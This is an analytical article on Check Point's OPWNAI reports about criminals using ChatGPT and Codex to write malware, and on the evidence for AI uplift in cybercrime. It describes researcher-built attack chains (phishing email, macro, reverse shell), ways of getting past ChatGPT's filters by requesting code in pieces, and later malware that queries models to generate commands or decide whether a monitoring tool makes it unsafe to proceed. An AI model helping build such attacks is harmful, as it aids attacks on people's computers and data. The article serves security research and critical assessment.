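# Check Point's "OPWNAI" reports on cybercriminals using ChatGPT to write malware

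## The reports, their publisher and the question they raised

In December 2022, the research arm of the Israeli security company Check Point began publishing posts about ChatGPT as a tool for cybercrime under the label OPWNAI. The name combines "pwn", hacker slang for taking over a computer, with "OpenAI", the company that makes ChatGPT. Check Point's researchers first had OpenAI's models write an attack, then looked for criminals who were trying the same thing. Their central claim was that someone who could not program could now get working malware (software that harms or spies on the computers it runs on) by asking for it in plain English. Whether that was true in 2022 is a separate question from whether it has made any difference to victims, and evidence on both has emerged slowly.

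### ChatGPT, Codex and the first tests

At the end of November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat interface to a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text or computer code in response to written requests. OpenAI (2022) had tuned the model from one in its GPT-3.5 series that finished training early that year. The main novelty was how easy it was to use. The service was free and conversational, and a user who disliked an answer could ask for a better one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported a million users within five days.

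OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate requests and ran an automatic content filter alongside it, but warned at release that the model "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that the filter would miss some unsafe content.

Codex, which Check Point used alongside ChatGPT, was a separate OpenAI model that turned plain-language descriptions into code. OpenAI (2021) had opened an improved version to selected developers in August 2021. Its training data included billions of lines of publicly available source code, it worked best in Python, and it powered GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers. OpenAI deprecated the Codex models in March 2023 and reused the name in 2025 for a largely unrelated product, a coding agent that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input.

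*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, said that people could misuse Codex for cybercrime. OpenAI's researchers tested this and concluded that the models "do not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development", though they expected more powerful models to bring advances. Seventeen months later, Check Point's researchers argued that the barrier had come down.

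Others were testing ChatGPT on attack tasks within days of its release. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, gave it a capture-the-flag challenge, a practice puzzle in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program. The flaw was a buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more input than its allotted memory can hold. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which an attacker can use to take control. CyberScoop's *ChatGPT shows promise of using AI to write malware* reports that ChatGPT recognised the flaw and wrote an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. The exploit failed because the input had the wrong number of characters. Dolan-Gavitt spotted the error and asked the model to look again, and its second answer was right.

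The puzzle was easy, the kind Dolan-Gavitt would set students near the start of a course. The model's nearly correct first answer is more informative than its eventual success, because it took an expert to notice what was wrong and send the model back to fix it. A beginner would have had a program that did not work and perhaps no idea why. Stephen Tong, founder of the security firm Zellic, told CyberScoop that ChatGPT was "really good at coming up with stuff that's 95% correct". How useful such output is depends on whether the user can correct the rest.

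The same reporting showed why filtering would be hard. ChatGPT refused outright to write an exploit for Apple's iPhone. But a request for one component of malware may not reveal its purpose, because much ordinary software also opens network connections and encrypts files. Benjamin Tan of the University of Calgary got past some of the safeguards by asking for a program in pieces.

### Four publications in four weeks

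Check Point's first post, *OpwnAI* (Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen, 2022), appeared on 19 December 2022 and presented an attack that used an email and code written by ChatGPT and Codex. *OPWNAI* (Check Point Research, 2023), published on 6 January 2023, described cases in which forum users showed off scripts they had made with ChatGPT. About a week later, the company published *Russian Hackers Attempt to Bypass OpenAI's Restrictions for Malicious Use of ChatGPT*, which covered forum discussions of how to get round the controls that kept the service out of Russia. It released a podcast episode, *AI Can Write Malware Now. Are We Doomed?* (Check Point Research, 2023), on 16 January. All four cover the same subject, but only the first two carry the OPWNAI label.

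Check Point, the posts' publisher, sells firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a network, and protection for email and individual computers, among other products. In the last quarter of 2025, security subscriptions brought in $325 million of its $745 million revenue, according to Check Point (2026). Cyber Talk's *Executive Thought Leadership* describes the company's research team as supplying intelligence to customers, analysing the attack data in a company system called ThreatCloud, and keeping the products up to date. Such data, which security software sends back from the computers it protects, is known as telemetry. The OPWNAI posts of December and January cite no telemetry and rely on the researchers' own experiment and on screenshots from forums.

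The political scientists Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018 for *A tale of two cybers*, 629 of them from commercial vendors. They argue that vendors publish free reports mainly to market their paid intelligence and protection, and therefore favour cases with an unusual technique or a prominent victim. Their dataset concerns espionage and attacks on civil society, so the bias they measured does not transfer directly to posts about forum scripts. However, the same commercial incentive applies to those posts, and few subjects in December 2022 were as novel as ChatGPT.

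In November 2025 the MIT Sloan School of Management withdrew a working paper co-written with executives of the vendor Safe Security. The paper attributed 80.83 percent of recorded ransomware events to criminals using AI. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense.

The OPWNAI posts are not nearly that bad. Check Point's researchers called the forum tools "pretty basic" and thought it was "still too early to decide" whether criminals would take to ChatGPT. The company's commercial interest had more effect on its choice of examples and its headlines, such as the podcast title. Readers can accept that each script existed, but the posts don't show how common such scripts were.

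### The parts of an attack

To judge how useful a script is to a criminal, one has to know where it fits in an attack. Security specialists often divide an attack into seven stages, using a scheme from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The attacker gathers information about the target, prepares the harmful file, delivers it, gets it to run, installs something lasting, sets up a channel for commands, and finally carries out the attack's purpose. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses this scheme to assess AI models at Google DeepMind.

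A common attack on an office starts with a phishing email, which impersonates a trusted sender. Spear-phishing targets a particular person or organisation. The attached document contains a macro, a small embedded program that criminals often abuse to fetch malware when someone opens the file. That malware may be a reverse shell, which makes the infected computer connect out to the attacker and accept commands. An outgoing connection helps the attacker because firewalls tend to be stricter about incoming ones. Finally, the attacker might run an infostealer, which finds files or credentials and sends them to the attacker, or ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment.

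Few criminals build all of this themselves. They trade stolen data, malware and know-how on online message boards called underground forums, and they can rent whole stages of an attack from specialists. The least skilled customers, known in security slang as script kiddies, attack with tools made by others and cannot write their own. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) call coding a fairly marginal skill in cybercrime, since most cybercrime relies on code, templates and services that already circulate. They consider administration, customer management and turning the proceeds into money to be the harder work. If they are right, many criminals did not need a machine that writes code.

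### What would count as uplift

Researchers call the quantity at issue uplift: what a person can do with an AI tool beyond what they could do with search engines, ready-made tools and hired help. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without it),

where the people without AI keep their search engines, documentation and other usual resources. A value of 1 means the AI added nothing. If people without AI cannot do the task at all, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no finite value; Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. They also recommend testing the AI alone, to find out whether the person is contributing anything or merely passing on the model's output.

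It helps to ask separately whether a tool saves cybercriminals time, whether it lets them do things they could not do before, and whether it leads to more harm to victims. Rodriguez and colleagues call the first effect "throughput uplift" (greater speed and scale) and the second "capability uplift" (sophisticated attacks within reach of more people). Harm is a separate question because a faster or more capable criminal may still get stuck at another stage.

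Check Point's own staff made more than one of these claims. Ben-Moshe and colleagues wrote that the technology "lowers the required entrance bar for low skilled threat actors", a claim about ability. Sergey Shykevich, who manages the company's threat intelligence group, told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Russian Hackers Try to Bypass ChatGPT's Restrictions For Malicious Purposes*, that ChatGPT "can make a hacker more cost-efficient", a claim about time and money. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier favored the claim about ability, writing in *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (2023), on his blog Schneier on Security, that the code "isn't that good" but gives script kiddies "new capabilities".

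Simple scripts that search a computer for documents, copy them into a folder and send the folder to another machine are already available online. Suppose a competent programmer needs an hour to find and adapt one, and twenty minutes to get the same result from ChatGPT. Measured in scripts per hour, U is then 3.

A user who cannot program could still obtain a working copy without ChatGPT by downloading the script, following a tutorial or paying someone on a forum, so U is close to 1 for that task. If an experimenter also took away the search engine, the novice would fail without AI and the ratio would be much higher, but only because of the choice of baseline. The case for new ability is stronger if the novice needs to change the script, say to collect a different kind of file, and can describe the change in English but could not have made it by hand. Even then, someone has to notice when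 the altered script is only 95 percent correct.

The script does no harm until it runs on a victim's computer. The criminal has to get it there, keep security software from blocking it, and find a use or a buyer for the files. If delivery is what limits the criminal, having more scripts won't lead to more victims.

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, measured time and ability separately in a randomised trial for the UK government's AI Security Institute. They set 157 people practice attacks between September 2025 and January 2026 and gave half of them AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI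 and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Most of the completion estimates, and the speed difference for novices, were statistically insignificant, so chance could account for them. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, although the models were far stronger than the ones Check Point had used three years earlier. The trial could not measure harm because the attacks had no victims.

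### Kinds of evidence

Much of the evidence since 2022 comes from researchers' trials like this one, or from less formal demonstrations like Check Point's. The result is often a proof of concept, code written to show that a technique works rather than to attack victims. A demonstration can show that a model can produce something, but it can't establish uplift without a comparison group, and it reveals little about beginners when experts write the prompts. Hughes and colleagues consider laboratory work a poor guide to what criminals adopt, since a method that succeeds in a well-resourced laboratory may take a criminal more resources than an old script that already works.

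Forum posts are more direct evidence about the people in question. They show what some users tried and what those users wanted others to believe about it, and the two may differ on a board where reputation has value. A handful of posts picked by a vendor also doesn't show how common such posts are. Large forum datasets solve that problem. Hughes and colleagues use CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages covering over 15 years, which lets researchers see how much of the discussion concerns AI and whether anyone reports success. It still omits criminals who keep their methods to themselves.

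Telemetry records malware that reached real computers, so it provides evidence about harm that talk does not. But it covers only machines running a given company's software, and a finished program rarely contains proof of who or what wrote it. Development files more often contain that proof. When an attacker leaves plans, drafts or exchanges with an AI model on an exposed server, investigators can trace how the malware was made and how much the attacker already knew. They can do this only when attackers are careless, and careless attackers may not be typical.

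## Trials by researchers: the attack Check Point had ChatGPT write

### The email, the macro and the reverse shell

In December 2022, Ben-Moshe and colleagues demonstrated an attack in which a phishing email leads to an Excel file whose macro downloads a reverse shell. ChatGPT and Codex wrote everything. The researchers "did not write a single line of code" and only put the parts together and ran the result.

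ChatGPT wrote the email, since Codex could produce only code. The researchers asked for a message posing as a hosting company. ChatGPT produced one, though a notice warned that the content might violate OpenAI's policy. They then asked for a version that got the recipient to download an Excel document, so they did not need to set up a phishing site. They judged the result "excellent".

The macro took more rounds. The researchers thought ChatGPT's first version was naive, and the improved version was still very basic. They stopped there because disguising and refining such code "can be a never-ending procedure". That is a fair reason to end a demonstration, but a criminal who needed the macro to get past security software would have had to keep going.

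Codex wrote the rest in Python. It wrote a reverse shell with a placeholder for the attacker's address, and a script that scans a computer for ports open to connections. Another script tested for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider send commands to a website's database. Codex also wrote a check for a sandbox, an isolated environment where defenders watch a suspicious program run. Python code needs an interpreter, which a victim's computer may lack, so Codex also supplied a way to convert the code to an ordinary Windows program. The researchers deliberately showed only the most basic form of each technique.

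Ben-Moshe and colleagues also had Codex write two small tools for defenders. One searches files for web addresses, and the other uses VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, to check how many of them flag a given file. They admitted that defenders had already published better versions of both tools and that "simple procedures" would stop the attack they had built. They reported no test against security software, so the demonstration showed that the models could write the parts of the attack, but not that those parts would have worked on a protected office computer.

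The email may have been the most useful part of the attack. In CyberScoop's *Reality check*, Asaf Cidon, a computer scientist at Columbia University who advises the security firm Barracuda, pointed out that most email attacks involve no malware. They trick people into handing over passwords or money, and Cidon expected ChatGPT to be "extremely good" at that. Less impressed was Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher known online as MalwareTech, who once wrote banking malware and in 2017 stopped the spread of the WannaCry ransomware. In MalwareTech's *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime*, he called the phishing email that ChatGPT wrote for him boilerplate. He argued that a criminal could do better by copying a real company's email and changing the words.

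### A program that asked Codex for new code

Intruders have to adapt to what they find on a victim's machine, so for their second experiment Ben-Moshe and colleagues built a short program that fetched its code from Codex while it ran. It could request code for a reverse shell and run whatever Codex returned. The operator could also give the program an instruction in plain English, which it passed to Codex before running the Python code it received.

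An attacker with a reverse shell can already send any command, so Codex only added translation for an operator who could not write the commands. Using Codex also made the attacker dependent on OpenAI. The program needed an account key, which OpenAI could cancel, and a model that OpenAI deprecated three months later. The program also ran Codex's code without checking it, so any mistake in the code would cause a failure on the victim's machine.

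Others later built programs on the same principle. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, found one called MalTerminal that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate its malicious code. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the team considers it the earliest known malware with a built-in language model. It relied on an OpenAI interface that closed in late 2023, so it must have been written before then. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant*, there is no evidence that anyone deployed it.

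Google first saw such malware in a live operation in June 2025, when the Russian state hacking group APT28 used a program called PROMPTSTEAL, or LAMEHUG, against Ukraine. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the program used an open model to generate commands for collecting system information and copying documents, ran them without checking them, and sent the results to the attackers. APT28 had little need of help with commands this simple, but leaving them out of the file may have made the program harder to recognise.

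The malware most similar to Check Point's program is HONESTCUE, which Google found in September 2025. It prompts Google's Gemini model for source code that downloads and launches another piece of malware, then compiles and runs that code in memory. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) attributes HONESTCUE to one person or a small group with "a modicum of technical expertise", probably still at the proof-of-concept stage.

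In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyzed two programs that query a language model. One was an infostealer that called OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in four places. Two of the calls requested the name of a technique for evading defenders, which the program logged but never used. Another requested a pause length between one and five seconds. The last requested a harmless-sounding message to send with the stolen data, and the program labeled the transmission as AI-enhanced. None of these calls helped the infostealer, and the extra traffic made it easier to notice. The program still logged that its AI features were fully operational. Unit 42 called this "AI theater". By default the program sent the stolen data to an address on the victim's computer, so its author may never have used it on anyone.

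The other program was a dropper, which installs further malware. Before doing so, it sent GPT-4 a description of the computer, including the programs running on it, and asked whether it was safe to proceed. In one logged run, GPT-4 advised against it because a monitoring tool was present. Malware authors usually handle this with a fixed list of programs to avoid. The list does most of the same job, but a defender who reads it learns what the malware is hiding from, and using GPT-4 instead conceals that.

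Only a minority of AI-related malware calls a model while running. The security company Arctic Wolf examined 22,331 files with signs of AI involvement, gathered between February 2025 and February 2026. About 8 percent contained code to do this, mostly for basic tasks such as making up names or messages.

More recent malware uses the model to choose actions instead of writing code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) reports on CLOSEDQUORUM, which Cisco's Talos research team described in September 2026. It has four commercial models vote on its next step, such as stealing data or making itself permanent on the machine, and needs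 no operator once installed. Check Point's program let the model write anything the operator asked for, whereas CLOSEDQUORUM restricts the models to a fixed list of actions. Someone has to design that list, but it leaves the models less to get wrong.

### How much the requests depended on expertise

Ben-Moshe and colleagues decided what code to ask for in their attack, though they wrote none of it themselves. CyberScoop noted that only an expert programmer would think to request a sandbox check or a test for SQL injection. Check Point's Sergey Shykevich conceded that "the attacker has to know what exactly he wants" and said that merely asking for malware would not produce anything really useful.

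Shykevich also said, in TechTarget's *How hackers can abuse ChatGPT to create malware*, that his team had not seen the models create anything "really sophisticated". He expected the main effect to be that more people would experiment with malicious code, because those who had never programmed could now do so. The December post had opened with a stronger claim, that the technology could help less skilled attackers "effortlessly launch cyber-attacks".

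Hutchins tried to get ChatGPT to write malware in early 2023. Although he had a decade of experience as a malware developer, he needed three hours to get one functional piece of code, in Python. He did get a file-encryption routine, which is a component of ransomware. When he asked ChatGPT to combine it with other features, the model put basic file operations in the wrong order, and combining components generally failed.

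Under Check Point's rule, people did this step. Its researchers asked for small parts one at a time and joined them up themselves. They mentioned that an AI could do this too, but did not demonstrate it.

In another trial, Hutchins asked ChatGPT for a program to steal cookies from the Chrome browser. Cookies are small records that websites use to recognise returning users, and a thief can sometimes use them to get into an account without the password. The program looked plausible but could not have worked. It had a placeholder where the user's name belonged, and on Hutchins's computer the cookies were in a different folder anyway. It also misread Chrome's storage format and could not decrypt the cookies. Even if it had worked, it would only have displayed the cookies on the victim's screen, because it had no function for sending them to the attacker.

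Hutchins spotted these errors because he could read the code and knew how Chrome and cookie stealers work. A beginner would have been stuck, as they would have been with the exploit that Dolan-Gavitt had to send back. Asking again did not help, because the model gave a different answer each time, which made the pieces harder to debug and fit together.

His trials were as informal as Check Point's, with one person and no comparison group. But an expert's difficulties are better evidence of what beginners can do than an expert's success, since a beginner is unlikely to do better.

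Hutchins also questioned whether beginners needed ChatGPT's code. He noted that thousands of ready-made examples are available through Google and that forums sell custom malware. Getting around ChatGPT's filter took time, and in most cases he could find the same example faster by searching. He mocked the idea of a hacker who understands malware design but can neither write code nor use a search engine.

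Hutchins's comparison probably favours search too much. He already knew what to look for, and he published no timings. A beginner could also ask ChatGPT to explain a script or an error message, which search results do less well. The threat intelligence firm Recorded Future, quoted by CyberScoop, thought ChatGPT lowered the barrier by providing examples and tutorials to people who "might not know where to start".

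In March 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Gut Check*, judged that for complex tasks an expert would find it easier to write malware from scratch than to correct ChatGPT's version. If beginners could not repair the code and experts did not need it, the people with most to gain were those who could fix a script but were slow to write one.

### The dispute over "polymorphic" malware

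On 17 January 2023, Shimony and Tsarfati, researchers at the security company CyberArk, made a bolder claim than Check Point's. In *Chatting Our Way Into Creating a Polymorphic Malware* (2023), they wrote that attackers could use ChatGPT to make malware that evades security products "with very little effort or investment". Polymorphic malware changes its own code from one copy to the next. Antivirus products once relied on signatures, stretches of code known from earlier malware, so they could not match a program whose code kept changing.

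CyberArk's design resembled Check Point's second program. An apparently harmless program on the victim's computer would request each malicious function from ChatGPT as needed, have the attacker's server confirm that the code worked, and then run it.

Hutchins called the claim misleading or false. He wrote that the example code did not work and that modern security products monitor what a program does as well as what its code looks like. Packaging Python code to run on Windows puts a wrapper around it, so changing the code underneath is pointless. The scheme would also fail if ChatGPT recognised the requests as malicious and blocked them. Criminals could already pay "crypting services", which do a better job of altering malware so that antivirus products fail to recognise it. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, also told TechTarget that better tools for producing variants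 existed, though he said ChatGPT might make the technique available to less skilled attackers.

Hutchins also objected that truly polymorphic malware rewrites itself without outside help, but this is mostly a matter of definition, since the malware is just as hard for a signature scanner to detect either way. CyberArk's design partly addressed his complaint about broken code, because it would keep requesting code until the code passed a test.

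His point about behaviour is harder to answer. Later in their post, Shimony and Tsarfati tied the evasion mainly to products that rely on signatures, and reported no test against any product. Evidence from 2026 supports a limited version of their claim. Signature-based antivirus missed 39 percent of the files in Arctic Wolf's collection, although some of those files were broken and would have done nothing. When the company ran samples in a laboratory, their behaviour revealed that they were malicious. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) similarly concluded that AI changes how people write malware, but existing behavioural detection still catches it.

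CyberArk's own experience also casts doubt on the promise of "very little effort". SoS-VO's *Security Experts Develop Method of Generating 'Highly Evasive' Polymorphic Malware Using ChatGPT*, a news summary, reports that the researchers took weeks to produce their proof of concept. They later built a tool called ChatyCaty and presented it at a security conference. HITB's *ChatGPT*, the conference abstract, says the tool pulls modules from ChatGPT that have passed tests in an isolated environment. The idea could therefore work, at least for professional security researchers with time to spend on it.

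### What newer models changed

Hutchins ran into the coding limits of early 2023 models, which newer models have overcome. Nathan Hamiel of Kudelski Security told Dark Reading in March 2023 that ChatGPT could not test whether its code worked. Coding agents can, so their users don't have to correct the code by hand as Hutchins did. One such agent wrote most of VoidLink, an elaborate malware framework for Linux servers. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The analysts had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit.

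Arctic Wolf concluded that even people who could not previously build working malware can now produce proofs of concept with features such as hiding from defenders. But some files in its collection still crashed at once because the model had written them to load a component that does not exist.

Hutchins had expected models to improve, but he thought better filters would keep unskilled people from using them to write malware. Criminals could also use models from companies other than OpenAI, though. More than half of the files that Arctic Wolf selected for manual review had names beginning with "deepseek", after the Chinese company whose R1 model appeared in January 2025.

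His argument about ready-made malware has held up better, because attackers can still download or buy it. Shykevich's condition that attackers must know exactly what they want has weakened. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that a novice had breached 14 companies by leaving the work to coding agents.

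## Forum posts: what criminals showed each other

Check Point's December experiment showed what security professionals could get from OpenAI's models. On 6 January 2023, Check Point Research published evidence from criminals, drawn from three threads that forum users had started in the last eleven days of December.

### Three threads from December 2022

On 29 December, a forum user started a thread called "ChatGPT – Benefits of Malware". He was using ChatGPT to recreate malware from published research, and he posted a Python infostealer as an example. It searched a computer for 12 common file types, including Office documents, PDFs and images, then compressed copies of them and uploaded them to a server. Check Point analysed the script and confirmed that it was a basic infostealer. The script did not secure the upload, so other people might also have been able to read the stolen files.

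He also posted a short Java program that downloaded PuTTY, a common and harmless tool for connecting to other computers, and secretly ran it. A criminal could change the program to download malware instead.

This author was experienced. He had previously shared scripts for use after breaking into a system, a C++ program that phished for login details, and cracked copies of SpyNote, which gives an attacker remote control of an Android phone. Check Point concluded that he wanted to show less able criminals how to use ChatGPT. But his results, like those of Check Point's own experiment, are little evidence of how well beginners would do.

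Eight days earlier, a user called USDoD had posted a Python script for encrypting files, and stressed that it was the first script he had ever created. When another user said it looked like OpenAI's code, USDoD confirmed that OpenAI had given him a "nice [helping] hand to finish the script". It is unclear from this how much of the script the model wrote.

Check Point found that the script was a hodgepodge of functions for signing, encrypting and decrypting files. It could encrypt everything in a folder, using a password written into the code, and decrypt it again. All of this has legitimate uses. Check Point wrote that a criminal could easily adapt the script to encrypt a whole computer, and could potentially turn it into ransomware "if the script and syntax problems are fixed". That condition is significant because Python will not run a file that contains a syntax error. Even a corrected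 version would have made poor ransomware, because a victim who found the script could read the password and recover the files.

The last thread, from 31 December, was about using ChatGPT to build a dark web marketplace, a hidden site where people trade stolen accounts, malware or drugs for cryptocurrency. The poster published code that fetched the current prices of Bitcoin, Monero and Ether from an outside service. Any shop that accepts cryptocurrency, lawful or not, needs those prices to charge its customers, and fetching them is a tiny part of building one. SC Media's *Cybercriminals are already using ChatGPT to own you* quotes the poster as writing for the "lazy ass skid" who can't be bothered to learn Python or JavaScript ("skid" is short for script kiddie). Check Point didn't describe the poster's background or any test of the code.

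Check Point looked at several forums, but all three threads were probably on the same one, BreachForums. Recorded Future's *I, Chatbot* (2023) says the infostealer and the encryption script were posted there, and ranks the forum as mid-tier. It also describes a marketplace tutorial on BreachForums that closely matches the one Check Point saw.

At the start of 2023, Check Point also found threads on other forums about making money with OpenAI's tools. Most proposed generating random pictures with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, and selling them on sites such as Etsy. One explained how to have ChatGPT write an e-book or a short chapter for sale. Check Point called these schemes fraudulent, though selling AI-made pictures is not fraud unless the seller deceives the buyer. Recorded Future found clearer deception, including people who said they sold e-books written by ChatGPT under false names.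 Some claimed to make more than $4,000 a day from such schemes, which the firm thought was probably an exaggeration to draw visitors to their profiles. Many of these schemes needed no programming, so they suited unskilled users better than malware did.

A week later, Check Point described Russian-language forum posts in which users asked for paid access to OpenAI's models and discussed getting around its country limits. Check Point believed the users were "most likely" trying to use ChatGPT in their everyday criminal work. Its screenshots showed that people wanted access but showed little of what anyone did with it. Shykevich had recently told SC Media that his team had seen few such experiments by Russian-speaking criminals.

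### A beginner at coding, but not at crime

Check Point wrote that some of its cases clearly showed that "many cybercriminals using OpenAI have no development skills at all", but three cases could not show that. Check Point described only USDoD as a non-developer, and even he had "limited technical skills" rather than none. The infostealer's author could program, and the marketplace author's ability is unknown. Check Point reported no victims of the scripts. Elsewhere in the post it was more careful, calling the tools basic and saying it was uncertain whether ChatGPT would become popular with criminals.

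USDoD may have been new to programming, but Check Point described him as a reputable member of the criminal underground who sold stolen databases and access to companies' networks. One of those databases held contact details for more than 80,000 members of InfraGard, a programme through which the FBI shares threat information with private companies.

KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reports that he got into InfraGard by applying in the name of the chief executive of a major US financial company, and that the FBI approved the application, apparently without reaching the real executive. He said he then used a simple program to collect the members' details. If the encryption script he posted that December was his first, someone else presumably wrote that program. His inability to code had not prevented the crime, which fits the view of Hughes and colleagues that coding is a fairly marginal skill in cybercrime.

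USDoD remained active after 2022. In an interview with KrebsOnSecurity, he admitted stealing data in 2024 from National Public Data, an American data broker, but denied leaking or selling it. The Record reports that he had posted the database on a criminal marketplace that April, and that it contained about 899 million unique Social Security numbers. In August 2024 he posted code, which he claimed to have written himself, for attacking websites through recently patched flaws in a popular WordPress theme. He may have learned to program by then, with or without AI, but the only evidence here is his own claim. That October, Brazilian police reportedly arrested a 33-year-old man on suspicion of being USDoD.

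### How the claim spread

Journalists soon overstated the January findings. Ars Technica reported in its headline that ChatGPT was enabling script kiddies to write functional malware. The functional malware Check Point had found came from an experienced programmer, and the script it found from a beginner was faulty.

SC Media called USDoD's script functional and left out the problems Check Point wanted fixed. Dark Reading's *Attackers Are Already Exploiting ChatGPT to Write Malicious Code* reported that people with "absolutely no coding experience" were developing malware. It also reported that a criminal had discussed using ChatGPT to create a fully automated marketplace, though it then quoted Check Point's description of the code for fetching prices.

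Check Point's Shykevich encouraged this reading when he told SC Media that if someone could get malware just by describing it, "everyone can do it now". He expected more sophisticated attacks using ChatGPT to appear within two or three months. He also said that OpenAI had added new controls an hour after the post came out.

On 10 January, Bruce Schneier wrote on his blog, Schneier on Security, that "we are seeing ChatGPT-written malware in the wild", though he did not know how much it would matter. Security specialists usually use "in the wild" for malware that attackers are using on real targets, but Check Point had found only scripts on a forum. Some of Schneier's readers were unconvinced, including Stéphane Bortzmeyer, who had used ChatGPT for programming. He called the report "quite far-fetched" and warned that the model made big mistakes that only an expert would spot.

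The claim then appeared in academic papers. In *Chatbots to ChatGPT in a Cybersecurity Space*, Qammar, Wang and colleagues (2023) cite Check Point for the statement that people with insufficient programming skills can use ChatGPT to create malicious code. Their example is the infostealer thread of 29 December, which they attribute to "USSoD". They evidently confused the thread's author, an experienced programmer, with USDoD, a self-declared beginner, and so credited the beginner with the programmer's working code.

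In *ChatGPT: More than a "Weapon of Mass Deception"*, a paper on the ethics of ChatGPT, Sison, Daza and colleagues (2023) turned the three cases into a general claim that criminals can use it to create file-stealing malware, lock computers for ransom, and build dark web marketplaces. They added that "very little technical knowledge is required" to automate the creation of malware, citing an Ars Technica article about a service that got round ChatGPT's restrictions. They acknowledged relying heavily on news and blog posts because few peer-reviewed articles existed yet. Much of the evidence came from the same three threads, though a reader who saw the claim in two papers, a security expert's blog and several news sites might think it well established.

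### Hutchins's charge of circular reporting

Marcus Hutchins, whose own attempts to get malware from ChatGPT had mostly failed, thought the forum posts were a product of publicity. Writing on MalwareTech in early 2023, he called them "circular reporting". He argued that security companies had spent months marketing ChatGPT as a revolutionary hacking tool, so it was no surprise that criminals were posting about it. He compared this to announcing that he had hidden a million dollars in a can of supermarket beans. People would look for the money and discuss it online, and he could then cite their discussions as evidence that it existed.

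The comparison works well for claims about how interested criminals were, because publicity would increase the number of threads about ChatGPT whether or not criminals found it useful. The comparison works less well for the infostealer, because Check Point examined the script and found that it did what its author said. Publicity can't explain that, though it might explain why he tried ChatGPT and posted the result.

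All three threads began after Check Point's first post on 19 December, so the people who started them could have read it, but there is no evidence that they did. Some criminals were interested in ChatGPT even earlier, as Recorded Future's sample of advertisements for ChatGPT money-making schemes, from a forum called Cracked, begins on 16 December. That does not rule out Hutchins's claim, because he blamed the whole security industry, and others had been publicising ChatGPT's ability to write attack code since the start of the month.

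The evidence of a loop is better after the January post. Recorded Future found that USDoD and the infostealer's author, who called himself 0x27, used articles by Check Point, Forbes and Ars Technica to promote themselves and raise their credibility ratings on BreachForums. Other members could see that a simple script made with ChatGPT might bring international press coverage. Later posts are therefore weaker evidence that criminals found ChatGPT useful.

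Hutchins said every forum example he had seen came from one of three groups: people selling access to ChatGPT, people who could already program and wanted attention for what they had built with it, and people who could not program and were asking why their code did not work. He added that most examples were in Python or PHP, which malware authors rarely use against Windows computers.

Check Point's cases mostly match this description. The infostealer and the encryption script were in Python, and SC Media describes the marketplace code as PHP. 0x27 could already program and welcomed the attention, though he also seems to have wanted to teach. USDoD is harder to categorize because his code was faulty, like that of Hutchins's non-programmers, but he presented it as an achievement instead of asking for help. The marketplace author may also have wanted attention, but it is unclear whether they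 could program.

None of the three was selling access to ChatGPT, but Recorded Future found a member of a Russian-language forum who offered to use it to write code to order for other criminals. Such a seller would have had ready buyers because OpenAI restricted access to ChatGPT by country.

Hutchins did not include a group for non-programmers who ended up with working malware. Check Point needed an example of such a person to support its claim about unskilled criminals, but did not find one in these threads.

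### Recorded Future's count

Recorded Future searched more widely and, in its report of 26 January 2023, counted about 1,582 references on the dark web and closed forums to criminals discussing and sharing code that ChatGPT had written.

It is hard to tell whether Recorded Future's 1,582 references are much more evidence than the three threads. Recorded Future did not define a reference, so one busy thread may account for many of them. It did not report how many people were involved or how many of the references led to working code. It also did not give the total number of posts on those forums, which readers would need to judge whether 1,582 is a lot.

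The firm's reading was closer to Hutchins's than the number suggests. Most threads about ChatGPT-written malware appeared to be speculation with no code attached. Most participants were probably non-technical and hoping to learn from experienced criminals. Much of the code that did appear resembled publicly available code, and the analysts expected most antivirus products to detect it. None of the activity had become as serious as ransomware or data extortion.

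Some of the code advertised as malware was not malware. One user of Cracked offered a bot for inflating play counts on the music site SoundCloud, but the script only made a basic request to the site. Other users tried to sell similarly simple scripts as malware. Recorded Future thought this was a scam aimed at unskilled criminals ("script kiddies") who could not tell useful code from useless code, the same group that ChatGPT was supposed to help.

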